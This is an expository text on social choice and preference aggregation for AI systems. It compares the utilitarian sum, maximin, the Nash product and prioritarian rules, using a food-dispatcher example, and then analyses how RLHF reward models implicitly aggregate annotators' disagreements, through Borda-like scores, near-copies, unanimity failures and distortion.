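The unit and zero point of each group's utilities are arbitrary, so the remote charities' scores of 1, 7 and 3 could be doubled to 2, 14 and 6 without changing anyone's preferences. The sums then become 19, 22 and 20, as they did when the remote charities counted double, and the utilitarian sum switches to Need first. The minima become 2, 4 and 6, so maximin switches to Rotation. The products become 144, 224 and 294, so the Nash product still picks Rotation.

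The sum's ranking changes because it weighs gains against losses. Moving from Shortest route to Need first lowers the nearby charities' utility by 5 points and the drivers' by 4. The remote charities gain 6 points on the old scale but 12 on the new one, which is more than the other groups' combined loss of 9. Maximin's ranking changes because it depends on which group is worst off. Under Rotation, the remote charities were far behind with 3 points, but with 6 they seem almost level with everyone else. The product's ranking stays the same because doubling one group's utilities doubles the product for every policy.

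Moving the zero point has different effects. If the remote charities' scores all rose by 5, to 6, 12 and 8, every sum would rise by 5 and Shortest route would still win. The products would become 432, 192 and 392, so the Nash product would switch to Shortest route. The minima would become 6, 4 and 7, so maximin would switch to Rotation.

| Rule | Can doubling one group's scale change the choice? | Can adding to one group's scale change it? | What the designer needs to know |
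|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | No | How one group's gains compare with another's losses |
| Nash product | No | Yes | The right zero point for each group |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | Which group is worse off |

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes the same distinction between comparing differences in utility and comparing levels. Deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket means comparing differences, which summing utilities requires. Deciding which friend has the hardest life means comparing levels, which maximin requires.

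### Finding a common scale

Some economists have held that comparing one person's utility with another's is meaningless because nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that people make these comparisons constantly, by imagining how they would feel with the other person's resources, tastes and upbringing. They make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but a mistaken judgement still has meaning. He thinks the comparisons are very difficult for unusual pleasures, such as a form of abstract art the observer doesn't enjoy, and much easier for ordinary goods and hardships. Someone building a dispatcher could reasonably conclude that going without food for a week is worse than getting home an hour late.

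More formal methods build their own assumptions into the scale. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) describes several, including the person trade-off that health economists use. If raising n people from a neutral state to state x is as good as raising one person from the neutral state to a very good one, then x scores 1/n. This puts everyone on one scale, but it assumes that benefits to different people add up, so it can't also be used as evidence for adding utilities. Another method counts the smallest changes in pleasure that a person can notice, which implies that a more sensitive person gains more from the same meal.

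Without any evidence about how the units compare, a designer can stretch each group's range so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. Rotation is three fifths of the way from the nearby charities' worst score, 4, to their best, 9, so it gets 0.6. The full results are:

| Policy | Nearby charities | Remote charities | Drivers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
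| Need first | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.68 |

This process, called normalisation, gives the same answer whatever units the groups started with, because it assumes that the step from worst policy to best matters equally to every group. If Shortest route leaves people hungry in remote areas, while Need first only gives drivers a longer day, that assumption is false, but the error would not be visible in the normalised table. Normalisation also gives a group that hardly cares which policy wins as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. It is easier to defend as a way to give each group an equal say than as a measurement of welfare.

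Money is another possible scale, and it can lead to the opposite choice. In an example from *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024), a firm can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Consumer surplus, the amount people would have paid beyond the price, totals $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with a single price, so the money scale favours the single price. Peitler and Schlag then normalise each group's surplus so that 1 is its surplus at a price of zero. Switching from separate prices to a single price raises the adults' normalised surplus from 0.25 to about 0.33 but lowers the students' from 0.25 to about 0.06. If the groups are the same size, the normalised sum favours separate prices. The money scale gives adults more influence because they are willing to spend more.

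Normalised scores also depend on which options the designer includes. Suppose someone proposes sending every van to the remote charities, day and night, with utilities of −1 for nearby charities, 7 for remote charities and −2 for drivers. Nobody prefers this to Need first, and two groups like it much less. But including it widens the range of utilities to between −1 and 9 for nearby charities and between −2 and 8 for drivers. The normalised sums become 2.0 for Shortest route, 2.1 for Need first, 2.03 for Rotation and 1.0 for the new policy, so the winner changes from Shortest route to Need first.

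A designer can prevent this by normalising over every possible policy instead of only those now available, but someone must then decide which policies count as possible. Peitler and Schlag point out that, with a related method, a planner who could freely choose the relevant set could justify nearly any decision.

### What rankings leave out

In 1950 Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a set of conditions that most people would accept. The rule should produce a complete and transitive collective ranking, whatever rankings people submit. If everyone prefers one option to another, so should the collective ranking. No single person should be a dictator whose preferences always prevail. The choice among a set of options should depend only on people's preferences among those options, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.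 A designer who uses only rankings to avoid comparing people must therefore give up at least one of these conditions.

Majority voting can violate transitivity. Suppose the nearby charities rank Shortest route first, then Rotation, then Need first. The remote charities rank Rotation first, then Need first, then Shortest route, while the drivers rank Need first, then Shortest route, then Rotation. Two of the three groups prefer Shortest route to Rotation, two prefer Rotation to Need first, and two prefer Need first to Shortest route, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Rules that give points for places in a ranking, such as the Borda count, avoid such cycles but violate independence.

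Peitler and Schlag use an example from the economist David Pearce to question whether independence is desirable. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option x to option y because they would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness that y would cure. Rankings of x and y show only that four of the children prefer x. A planner could learn what is at stake by asking how those four would rank an option in which they themselves died, but under independence the planner can't use their answers because that option isn't available.

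Measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't remove the impossibility either. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that it remains even if everyone has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, as long as utilities can't be compared between people. If levels are comparable, maximin can meet Arrow's conditions, and if differences are comparable, so can the sum. For instance, the sum ranks Shortest route above Rotation by 18 to 17, and those totals depend only on the groups' utilities for those two policies. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, therefore thinks that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems. This is right only if the system has a sound basis for the comparisons, which a table of numbers doesn't guarantee.

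### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Comparability allows both the sum and maximin, so a designer still needs a reason to prefer one of them. In 1955 Harsanyi proved that three premises lead to a sum:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
2. The collective ranking of gambles meets them too.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the Pareto principle, applied before anyone knows how the gamble turns out.)

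It follows that a weighted sum of individual utilities represents the collective ranking:

W(x) = Σ_i w_i × u_i(x)

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with an example. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so on each person's scale a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The collective scale assigns 1 to giving each of them a banana and 0 to giving each a coconut. The task is to find the collective value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

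In one coin toss, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives each a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are therefore equally good for each of them, and by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall.

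The collective ranking also follows expected utility, so both tosses must have the same average value. Two coconuts are worth 0, so the value of Ann getting the apple and Bob the strawberry must equal the value of Ann getting the apple and Bob a coconut, plus the value of Ann getting a coconut and Bob the strawberry.

Those two values are easy to find. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's interests are at stake, and an apple is as good for her as a chance a of a banana. The apple is therefore worth a × w, where w is the collective value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob. By the same reasoning, the strawberry is worth s × v, where v is the collective value of a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann. The total is:

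W = (w × a) + (v × s)

The proof shows that the values must be added, but it does not determine the size of w and v. They depend on how good it is for Ann to have the best fruit while Bob has the worst, which is an interpersonal comparison. In the dispatcher's case, the winning policy changes when the remote charities' weight crosses 1.5, and the premises are consistent with weights on either side of that number.

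Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This puts everyone on the same utility scale with equal weights. But the principle makes sense only if levels of well-being are already comparable between people, so the designer still has to compare them.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody uses the same probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes when applying it to AI objectives. If drivers think a mountain road will probably flood and the remote charities don't, both groups may favour the same plan for incompatible reasons, so their agreement is a poor guide to whether it is good. The theorem also assumes the Pareto principle, but small departures from it are less serious. *On the stability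 of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that when the principle nearly holds, the collective utility is close to a weighted sum.

### What the sum is a sum of

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's proof but denied that it supported utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up well-being, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities need not measure.

Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of about 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other 0, their total utility is about 3.16. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but adding up utilities ranks the equal outcome higher. Harsanyi's formula would then produce a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when the person receiving it is worse off.

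One reply, Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi's choice of scale by arguing that words such as "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory. People could say that one life was better than another, but nothing settled whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi has proposed a reasonable way to make a vague word precise rather than mistaken one quantity for another, and the dispute is about semantics.

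Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a formal reply. They start with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, as the classical utilitarians did, and assume that this observer can extend the ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, the observer's measure of each person's well-being must match that person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. The argument is valid, but a critic who thinks well-being and attitudes to risk are separate can reject the assumption that the ranking extends to gambles in this way.

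These replies defend the sum better as an ethical theory than as an engineering method. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. With everyone on one scale, the sum is utilitarian if people should be neutral about risks to their well-being and prioritarian if they should avoid such risks. A designer who estimates utilities from real people's choices between gambles will also capture those people's caution or recklessness, and the system will treat it as information about whose needs matter.

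### Diamond's coin toss

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, the economist Peter Diamond (1967) argued against the premise that the collective ranking should follow expected utility. Suppose two equally needy charities could receive a load of food that can't be split. Each charity has a utility of 9 if it gets the load and 1 if it doesn't. Sending the load to either charity gives a total utility of 10, and tossing a coin to decide gives an expected total of 10, so ranking by expected total utility makes all three options equally good. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both charities a chance.

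The Nash product can capture this preference if the designer multiplies expected utilities. Each charity's expected utility from the coin toss is 5, so the product is 25, compared with 9 for giving the load to either charity. But a rule that ranks a toss between two equally good outcomes above either outcome violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Once the coin has landed, the product is 9 whichever charity won, so the rule would rank another toss above delivering the load. A dispatcher that used this rule would have to commit to the first result.

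Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, keeps Harsanyi's framework by changing what counts as an outcome. If a social state includes how people came to receive things, then losing a fair draw and never having had a chance are different states, and people can assign them different utilities. This answers Diamond's objection, but the designer must now measure how much people value a fair procedure as well as the food.

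### The case for each rule

#### The utilitarian sum

Apart from Harsanyi's theorem, the best argument for the sum is that it counts a gain the same whoever gets it. A person with an equal chance of belonging to any of the dispatcher's three groups has an expected utility of 6 under Shortest route, 5.67 under Rotation and 5 under Need first. If she maximises expected utility, she will always choose the policy with the highest sum. Harsanyi made this argument in 1953 and took it to express impartiality.

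Maximising total utility also often means spreading goods more equally, because a charity's tenth crate usually does less good than its first. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about designing advanced AI, warns that intuitions about distributing goods may not apply to distributing utility. It argues that Harsanyi's premises are more trustworthy than the wish to add a separate term for equality.

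However, this tendency towards equality depends on people having similar needs. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more utility from every resource than anyone else does. If an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of pleasure and the monster 100, the sum gives the monster every apple. The online textbook chapter *Ethical Frameworks for Strategic AI* has a milder case, in which three agents share a budget of 100. Their utilities are their shares raised to the power of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, so additional money helps the third agent most:

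| Rule | Shares of the budget | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 2, 2, 96 | 1.2, 1.4, 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Nash product | 18, 32, 50 | 2.4, 5.7, 22.9 | 30.9 |
| Maximin | 80, 14, 6 | 3.7, 3.7, 4.2 | 11.7 |

The first agent gets as much as 2 under the sum only because the calculation allowed no smaller share.

A real utility monster may be unlikely, but bad measurement could well make an ordinary group look like one. If a group reports larger numbers because it is more optimistic or more willing to exaggerate, the sum will favour it as strongly as if its utilities really were larger. Normalisation limits this by capping every group at 1, but it also caps a group whose need really is exceptional.

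#### Maximin

Maximin's usual defence comes from Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would guard against the worst position because they might have to live with it permanently. Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to defend the sum, and the two results differ because Rawls's choosers don't maximise expected utility. Maximin is most persuasive when the stakes are high and the result is irreversible. The worst-off group has an obvious complaint if the system makes it poorer to benefit people who already have more.

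It also requires less information in one respect, since a designer needs to know who is worst off but not how much anyone gains. In later work Rawls compared people's shares of "primary goods", such as income and rights, instead of their utility. For the dispatcher, the equivalent might be kilograms of food per hungry person, which is easier to check than utility.

The drawback of maximin is that a tiny gain for the worst-off group outweighs any loss to everyone else. A new policy with utilities of 9, 3.9 and 9 would lose to Need first, which has utilities of 4, 7 and 4, because the new policy's minimum is 0.1 lower. In the textbook example, maximin gives 80% of the budget to the agent who benefits least from money. The worst-off group also may not be the one people are worried about. Need first wins the original comparison because its worst-off groups, nearby charities and drivers, still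 get 4.

#### The Nash product

The Nash product needs no common unit, which is a major advantage when nobody knows whether a point of utility for a driver is worth the same as a point for a charity. It responds to proportional changes, so doubling one group's utility offsets halving another's. This protects groups with low utility without ignoring everyone else. Nash derived it in 1950 as the only bargaining solution that treats the parties symmetrically, leaves no mutual gain unused, doesn't depend on the units of utility and doesn't change when unchosen options disappear.

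The product rule's choice depends on where zero is set. In bargaining, zero is what each party gets if they fail to agree. If the remote charities would have to close without the dispatcher, and closing is 5 points below zero on their original scale, their utilities become 6, 12 and 8. The product is then highest for Shortest route, as it was when the earlier example added 5 to their scores. The rule now selects the policy the remote charities like least because they have more to lose if there is no agreement. This may realistically predict how weak parties fare in negotiations, but it is a strange way to define fairness.

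A designer can choose a different zero, such as the minimum needed for a decent life, but must justify it. The rule also fails when anyone's utility is below zero. Two negative utilities multiply to a positive number, so making both people worse off could raise the score.

#### Priority to the worse off

A prioritarian rule applies a curve that flattens as utility rises, such as the square root, and then adds up the results. On the original table, the square roots sum to 6.83 for Shortest route, 6.65 for Need first and 7.02 for Rotation, so Rotation wins. Rotation can win under this rule because each extra point counts for less as a group becomes better off, whereas it could never win outright under the earlier repair, which gave the remote charities a fixed extra weight.

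The appeal of this approach is that it takes the worse off seriously without giving them absolute priority. The designer can also adjust how much priority they get. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, note that the sum, the product and maximin belong to one family, which a standard formula represents as:

W_α(x) = Σ_i u_i(x)^(1−α) / (1−α)

The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary sum, and as α grows, it approaches maximin. When α is 1, a sum of logarithms replaces the formula and ranks options in the same order as the Nash product. With the dispatcher's numbers, Shortest route wins when α is below about 0.3, Need first wins when it is above about 2.6, and Rotation wins in between. Stakeholders who disagree about the exact value of α may therefore still agree on Rotation.

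The rule needs everyone's utilities on the same scale, with a shared zero point, and a designer cannot calculate how steep the curve should be. The rule can also override a person's interests when nobody else is involved. Suppose someone can have a utility of 4.5 for certain or a coin toss between 9 and 1. The coin toss has an expected utility of 5, so it is better for her. But the average of the square roots of 9 and 1 is 2, while the square root of 4.5 is about 2.12, so the rule ranks the certain option higher. Some philosophers accept this and reject the Pareto principle for gambles. Others think refusing someone a risk that is good for her and affects nobody else is a serious flaw.

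### Which rule people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested how well these rules match people's intuitions. They asked US adults recruited online to imagine that a health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. The proposals would lower the cost of a medical visit, shorten the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, or add years of life. Participants picked the "best compromise".

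In one scenario, a proposal would save one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another would save every group $51. The sum favours the unequal proposal by 203 to 153, and the product favours the equal one by 132,651 to 10,201. Because such numbers are hard to take in, some participants also saw charts. One kind showed each proposal as an area, where the largest area has the highest sum, and the other showed it as a box, where the largest volume has the highest product. The researchers assigned 102 people to each condition:

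| Charts | Chose the product's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 17% | 42% |
| Area | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 76% |

Random guessing would give 33%. People clearly favoured the option with the highest product of utilities, most often when they saw the area chart, which should have made the option with the highest sum more attractive. The weak result for people without charts when the rules agreed suggests that many found the bare numbers confusing.

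These scenarios leave some doubt about why people chose as they did, because they used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101. Ties aside, the sum and product then favour different proposals only when one gives 1, 101 and 101 and another gives 51 to everyone. The product's option was therefore the equal split, which maximin also favours, so participants may simply have liked equality. But Moore and colleagues found the same trend in scenarios with random amounts from 1 to 101, and report that people also preferred the product's choices to maximin's. The product also did better than a sum with an inequality penalty, at every penalty size where the two rules differed.

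A utilitarian could also reply that participants compared dollars, minutes and years, not utilities. If utility rises with the logarithm of dollars, so that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, then the option with the highest product of dollars also has the highest sum of utilities. The study is good evidence that people dislike adding up raw benefits, but it can't show that they would reject adding up utilities. Asking for a "compromise" may also have made balanced options more attractive than asking for the best policy would have.

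Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Justin Bruner and by Norman Frohlich and colleagues in which participants preferred maximising the total to maximising the minimum. People seem to want a rule somewhere between the sum and maximin, although their preference doesn't settle which rule is right.

The choice between adding and multiplying utilities matters more in some applications than in others. Moore and colleagues found that the two rules disagreed in 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a project that lists values for and against everyday actions, but in only 0.7% of cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about dilemmas for self-driving cars.

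### When the population can change

All these rules assume a fixed set of people. Eckersley argues that decisions affecting who will exist create a deeper problem, because strong moral intuitions about populations contradict one another. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius and others have proved many such results. A simplified version, with invented numbers, compares three populations:

| Population | People and their welfare |
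|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| B | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 people at 1 |
| C | 1,010 people at 3 |

Suppose population A has 10 people with excellent lives. B has the same 10 people, now better off, plus others whose lives are worth living, so B seems at least as good as A. C has as many people as B, with no inequality and higher total wellbeing, so C seems better than B. Yet many people firmly believe that A is better than C, where everyone's life is barely worth living. No utility function can respect all three judgements, because it would have to score B at least as high as A, C higher than B, and A higher than C. Learning the function from people's choices doesn't help, since their choices will contain the same inconsistency.

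A designer could give up one of the judgements, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible in a system that makes high-stakes decisions, because there is so little agreement on which one to give up. He proposes making the system uncertain about its objective. It could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank, in which case it must leave at least two of the comparisons in the circle open. Or it could give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better than C.

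Uncertainty can't remove the conflict entirely. Eckersley proves that for a circle of n judgements, any consistent set of probabilities leaves at least one judgement with a 1/n or greater chance of being violated. For three judgements, that is at least a one-in-three chance. But the system can still use its uncertainty, for example by acting only when one option is clearly more likely to be best and otherwise asking a person to decide.

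This is a strong argument against a single, certain objective for systems whose decisions change who will be born, such as one that divides a health budget between fertility treatment and care for the elderly. It is weaker for the food dispatcher, which serves people who already exist. Eckersley conjectures that similar conflicts arise between other goals, such as freedom and well-being. Asking a person also has limits, because supervisors share the conflicting intuitions, and when the dispatcher can't rank two routes, the food may spoil before anyone answers.

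## What training on human comparisons does with disagreement

Developers of language models seldom choose openly between aggregation rules such as the sum and the Nash product. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect pairwise comparisons of the model's responses, fit one reward model to all the comparisons, and train the language model to earn high scores from it. When annotators disagree, the fitting procedure combines their conflicting choices into one score for each response, so it works as an aggregation rule even if nobody intended it to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what that rule is and where it fails.

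### From comparisons to a trained model

An annotator sees a prompt and two responses, and picks the better response. The reward model gives each response y a score r(y). The Bradley–Terry formula, which modelled drivers' choices between charities earlier, gives the annotator a chance of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))) of picking y over y′. To make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, training minimises a loss with one term for each comparison:

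Loss = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

A term in the loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score, and close to zero when the chosen response is far ahead. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer X to Y and there are no other responses. The best fit puts X's score ahead of Y's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, because that gap predicts a 60% chance of choosing X. The fit would be the same if every annotator were undecided and picked X 60% of the time, so you can't tell from the scores whether annotators disagree with each other or are each unsure.

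The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without moving too far from the original model:

maximise E[r(y)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the new model's distribution over responses and π₀ is the original model's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the penalty for moving away from π₀. For a single prompt, the best π gives each response its original probability times e^(r(y)/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

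If the original model gives X and Y equally often, a λ of 1 makes the new model give X 60% of the time, as often as a randomly chosen annotator would pick it. A λ of 0.1 raises this to 98%. Strong training, with a low λ, can thus make the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers, and it magnifies any mistake in the scores.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Under Borda count, a response earns a point each time an annotator ranks it above another response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard fit orders responses by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

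The proof assumes that the developer knows what share of people prefer each response to each other one, that all pairs count equally, and that every response can receive its own score. It has three steps:

1. Raising y's score slightly changes the loss at a rate that depends on two totals: the chances the model gives y of beating each response, and the shares of people who actually prefer y to each response.
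2. At the best fit, no small change can reduce the loss, so the two totals must be equal. Counting y against itself as a tie, this means Σ_z 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))) = Σ_z P(y over z).
3. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a larger total on the right must have a higher score. The total on the right is the response's Borda score divided by the number of annotators, plus a half for the tie.

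Suppose five annotators compare answers to a medical question. Three prefer X, which is brief, to Y, which is thorough, and two prefer Y to X, so X wins. The developer then adds Z, a copy of Y with one clumsy sentence, which everybody thinks is slightly worse than Y. Three annotators now rank the answers X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X:

| Response | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda score | Fitted score |
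|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.31 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1.24 |

Y now has the highest score, although three of the five people still prefer X to Y. The fitted scores predict that 42% of people prefer X to Y (the true figure is 60%), 78% prefer X to Z (also 60%) and 82% prefer Y to Z (100%). These errors cancel out when each response's percentages against the other two are added together. If the original language model gives all three answers equally often, training with a λ of 0.1 makes it give Y about 95% of the time. Without Z, the same training would have made it give X 98% of the time.

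Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. Critics reply that this tendency rewards bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. In the example, everybody ranks Y first or second, while two people rank X last. That would be a fair argument for Y as a compromise if Z were a different answer. The argument is even weaker here because Z is only a copy of Y, so ranking X below both versions reveals almost nothing about those two people beyond their original preference for Y.

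Borda count violates independence, one of Arrow's conditions, so a third response can reverse the order of the other two. Developers may apply this rule without knowing it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that it can enter through the training objective even when developers mean to stay neutral about aggregation.

Many developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows a different rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. X would win both of its contests and come first, with or without Z. But this method treats a 51–49 split as if it were unanimous, so it discards even more information about minorities.

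### Near-copies and how to discount them

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, with the points reordered or a word replaced by a synonym. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a near-copy can substantially change the standard method's scores, however close the copy is to the original.

Their remedy weights each response by how distinctive it is. They treat possible responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space nearer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. A near-copy takes most of its share from the original, so the two together have about as much weight as the original had alone.

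To test this, Procaccia and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris. They used the same model to simulate three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. With the standard method, descriptions about romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies, when descriptions about art overtook them. With the weighted method, the averages hardly changed. The researchers designed this case to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how often near-copies cause trouble in practice.

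The weights also depend on how the developer measures similarity. A poor measure might treat "take this with food" and "don't take this with food" as copies, even though they give opposite advice. And the guarantee assumes that people judge near-copies almost alike, which isn't true of the medical answers, since all five annotators prefer Y to Z. If X has a weight of 1/2 and Y and Z have 1/4 each, X's weighted win rate is 55% and Y's is 57.5%, so Y still wins. Merging Y and Z before the comparison would restore X's win.

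### Ranking a pair against everyone's view

Borda count at least satisfies unanimity. If everybody prefers y to y′, anyone who ranks y′ above some third response also ranks y above it, so y earns more points. Real reward models can fail even this test because they can't set each response's score independently. They have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate scores from features of the text, and an adjustment that improves the scores for one pair can make them worse for another.

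Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that the standard fit can fail basic tests of this kind when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with three responses. The following version uses invented features and numbers. All the annotators care about politeness twice as much as detail, so they all rank the responses A, C, B:

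| Response | Detail | Politeness | Annotators' utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The reward model's two weights can take any values whose squares add up to 1. The best fit gives detail a weight of 0.998 and politeness 0.055, which wrongly puts C below B. Weights in the annotators' proportions would rank all three responses correctly, but their loss is 1.68, against 1.34 for the fitted weights. A has much more detail than B and C, so weight on detail widens A's large gap over each of them and greatly reduces the loss. B and C are so similar that ranking them the wrong way round adds very little to the loss.

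The example depends on the limit on the weights. Without it, the reward model could make every gap arbitrarily wide while keeping the correct proportions. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that disagreement creates a similar limit, because a wide gap on a disputed pair adds a large penalty for every annotator who preferred the lower-scored option.

A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable limit on their parameters. The proofs use specially constructed cases, so they don't show how common the failure is.

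In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured how often a reward model reverses majority preferences, using data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups deliberate. In each of 2,710 votes, five people had ranked four AI-written statements. They repeatedly sampled 500 votes and used the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a reward model that was a weighted sum of 768 fixed text features. On average, the model reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed and 22.7% of those on which only a majority did. Borda compromises may explain some of the majority reversals, but they can't explain the unanimous ones. Many developers train the features along with the weights, so these figures may not apply to their reward models.

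Nasipuri and colleagues reduced the two rates to 0.4% and 1.7% with a method that directly penalises the weighted sum's errors on agreed pairs. They calculated these rates on the votes they had used for fitting, so the rates don't show how well the method ranks new responses.

Hollender and Kraiczy would change the data instead. They proved that a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses evenly, all the differences have the same size, and at least two annotators have different priorities. No real dataset meets all these conditions, but a developer can get closer by rescaling the differences and collecting more comparisons of the kinds that are missing. In the example, the developer would collect more pairs that differ mainly in politeness.

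### What comparisons hide about intensity

Even a model that fits the comparisons perfectly is limited by the information they contain. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 unit of utility from response y and nothing from y′, while 40% gain 5 units from y′ and nothing from y. The average gain is 0.6 for y and 2 for y′, so y′ is better by 1.4 units per user. But if everyone picks the response that is better for them, y wins by 60 to 40. The comparisons would be the same if both groups gained equally from their preferred response.

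When people sometimes choose the response that is worse for them, their choices carry some information about how much they care, because those who care little make such choices more often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models this with utilities from 0 to 1 and a separate Bradley–Terry formula for each person, which multiplies the gap between that person's two utilities by a number β. A higher β means people choose more reliably. On this scale, the two groups' gains become 0.2 and 1. When β is 5, y wins only 44% of comparisons, because many of its mild supporters pick y′ by chance. When β is 10, y wins 53%. More reliable choices therefore lead to the wrong answer here, because they reveal less about how much people care.

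Gölz and colleagues measure the loss in average utility as "distortion". For a given population, they divide the highest average utility that any policy could achieve by the average utility that the method achieves with unlimited comparisons. If the method picks y in the example, the ratio is 2/0.6, or about 3.3. A method's distortion is the largest ratio over all possible populations, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

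No method can guarantee a distortion of 1 from one comparison per person. In the proof, a small minority has a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest. Everybody else has a utility of 0 for the special response and a small positive utility for all the others. With groups of the right sizes, every pair of responses splits 50–50, so the data can't reveal which response is special, though its average utility is much the highest. The best guarantee that any method can offer is

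(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5 when it is 10.

The standard method does worse than this. If training sets no limit on how far the language model can move from the original, the method's distortion is between about β and β²/4 when β is large. If the model has to stay close to the original, the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

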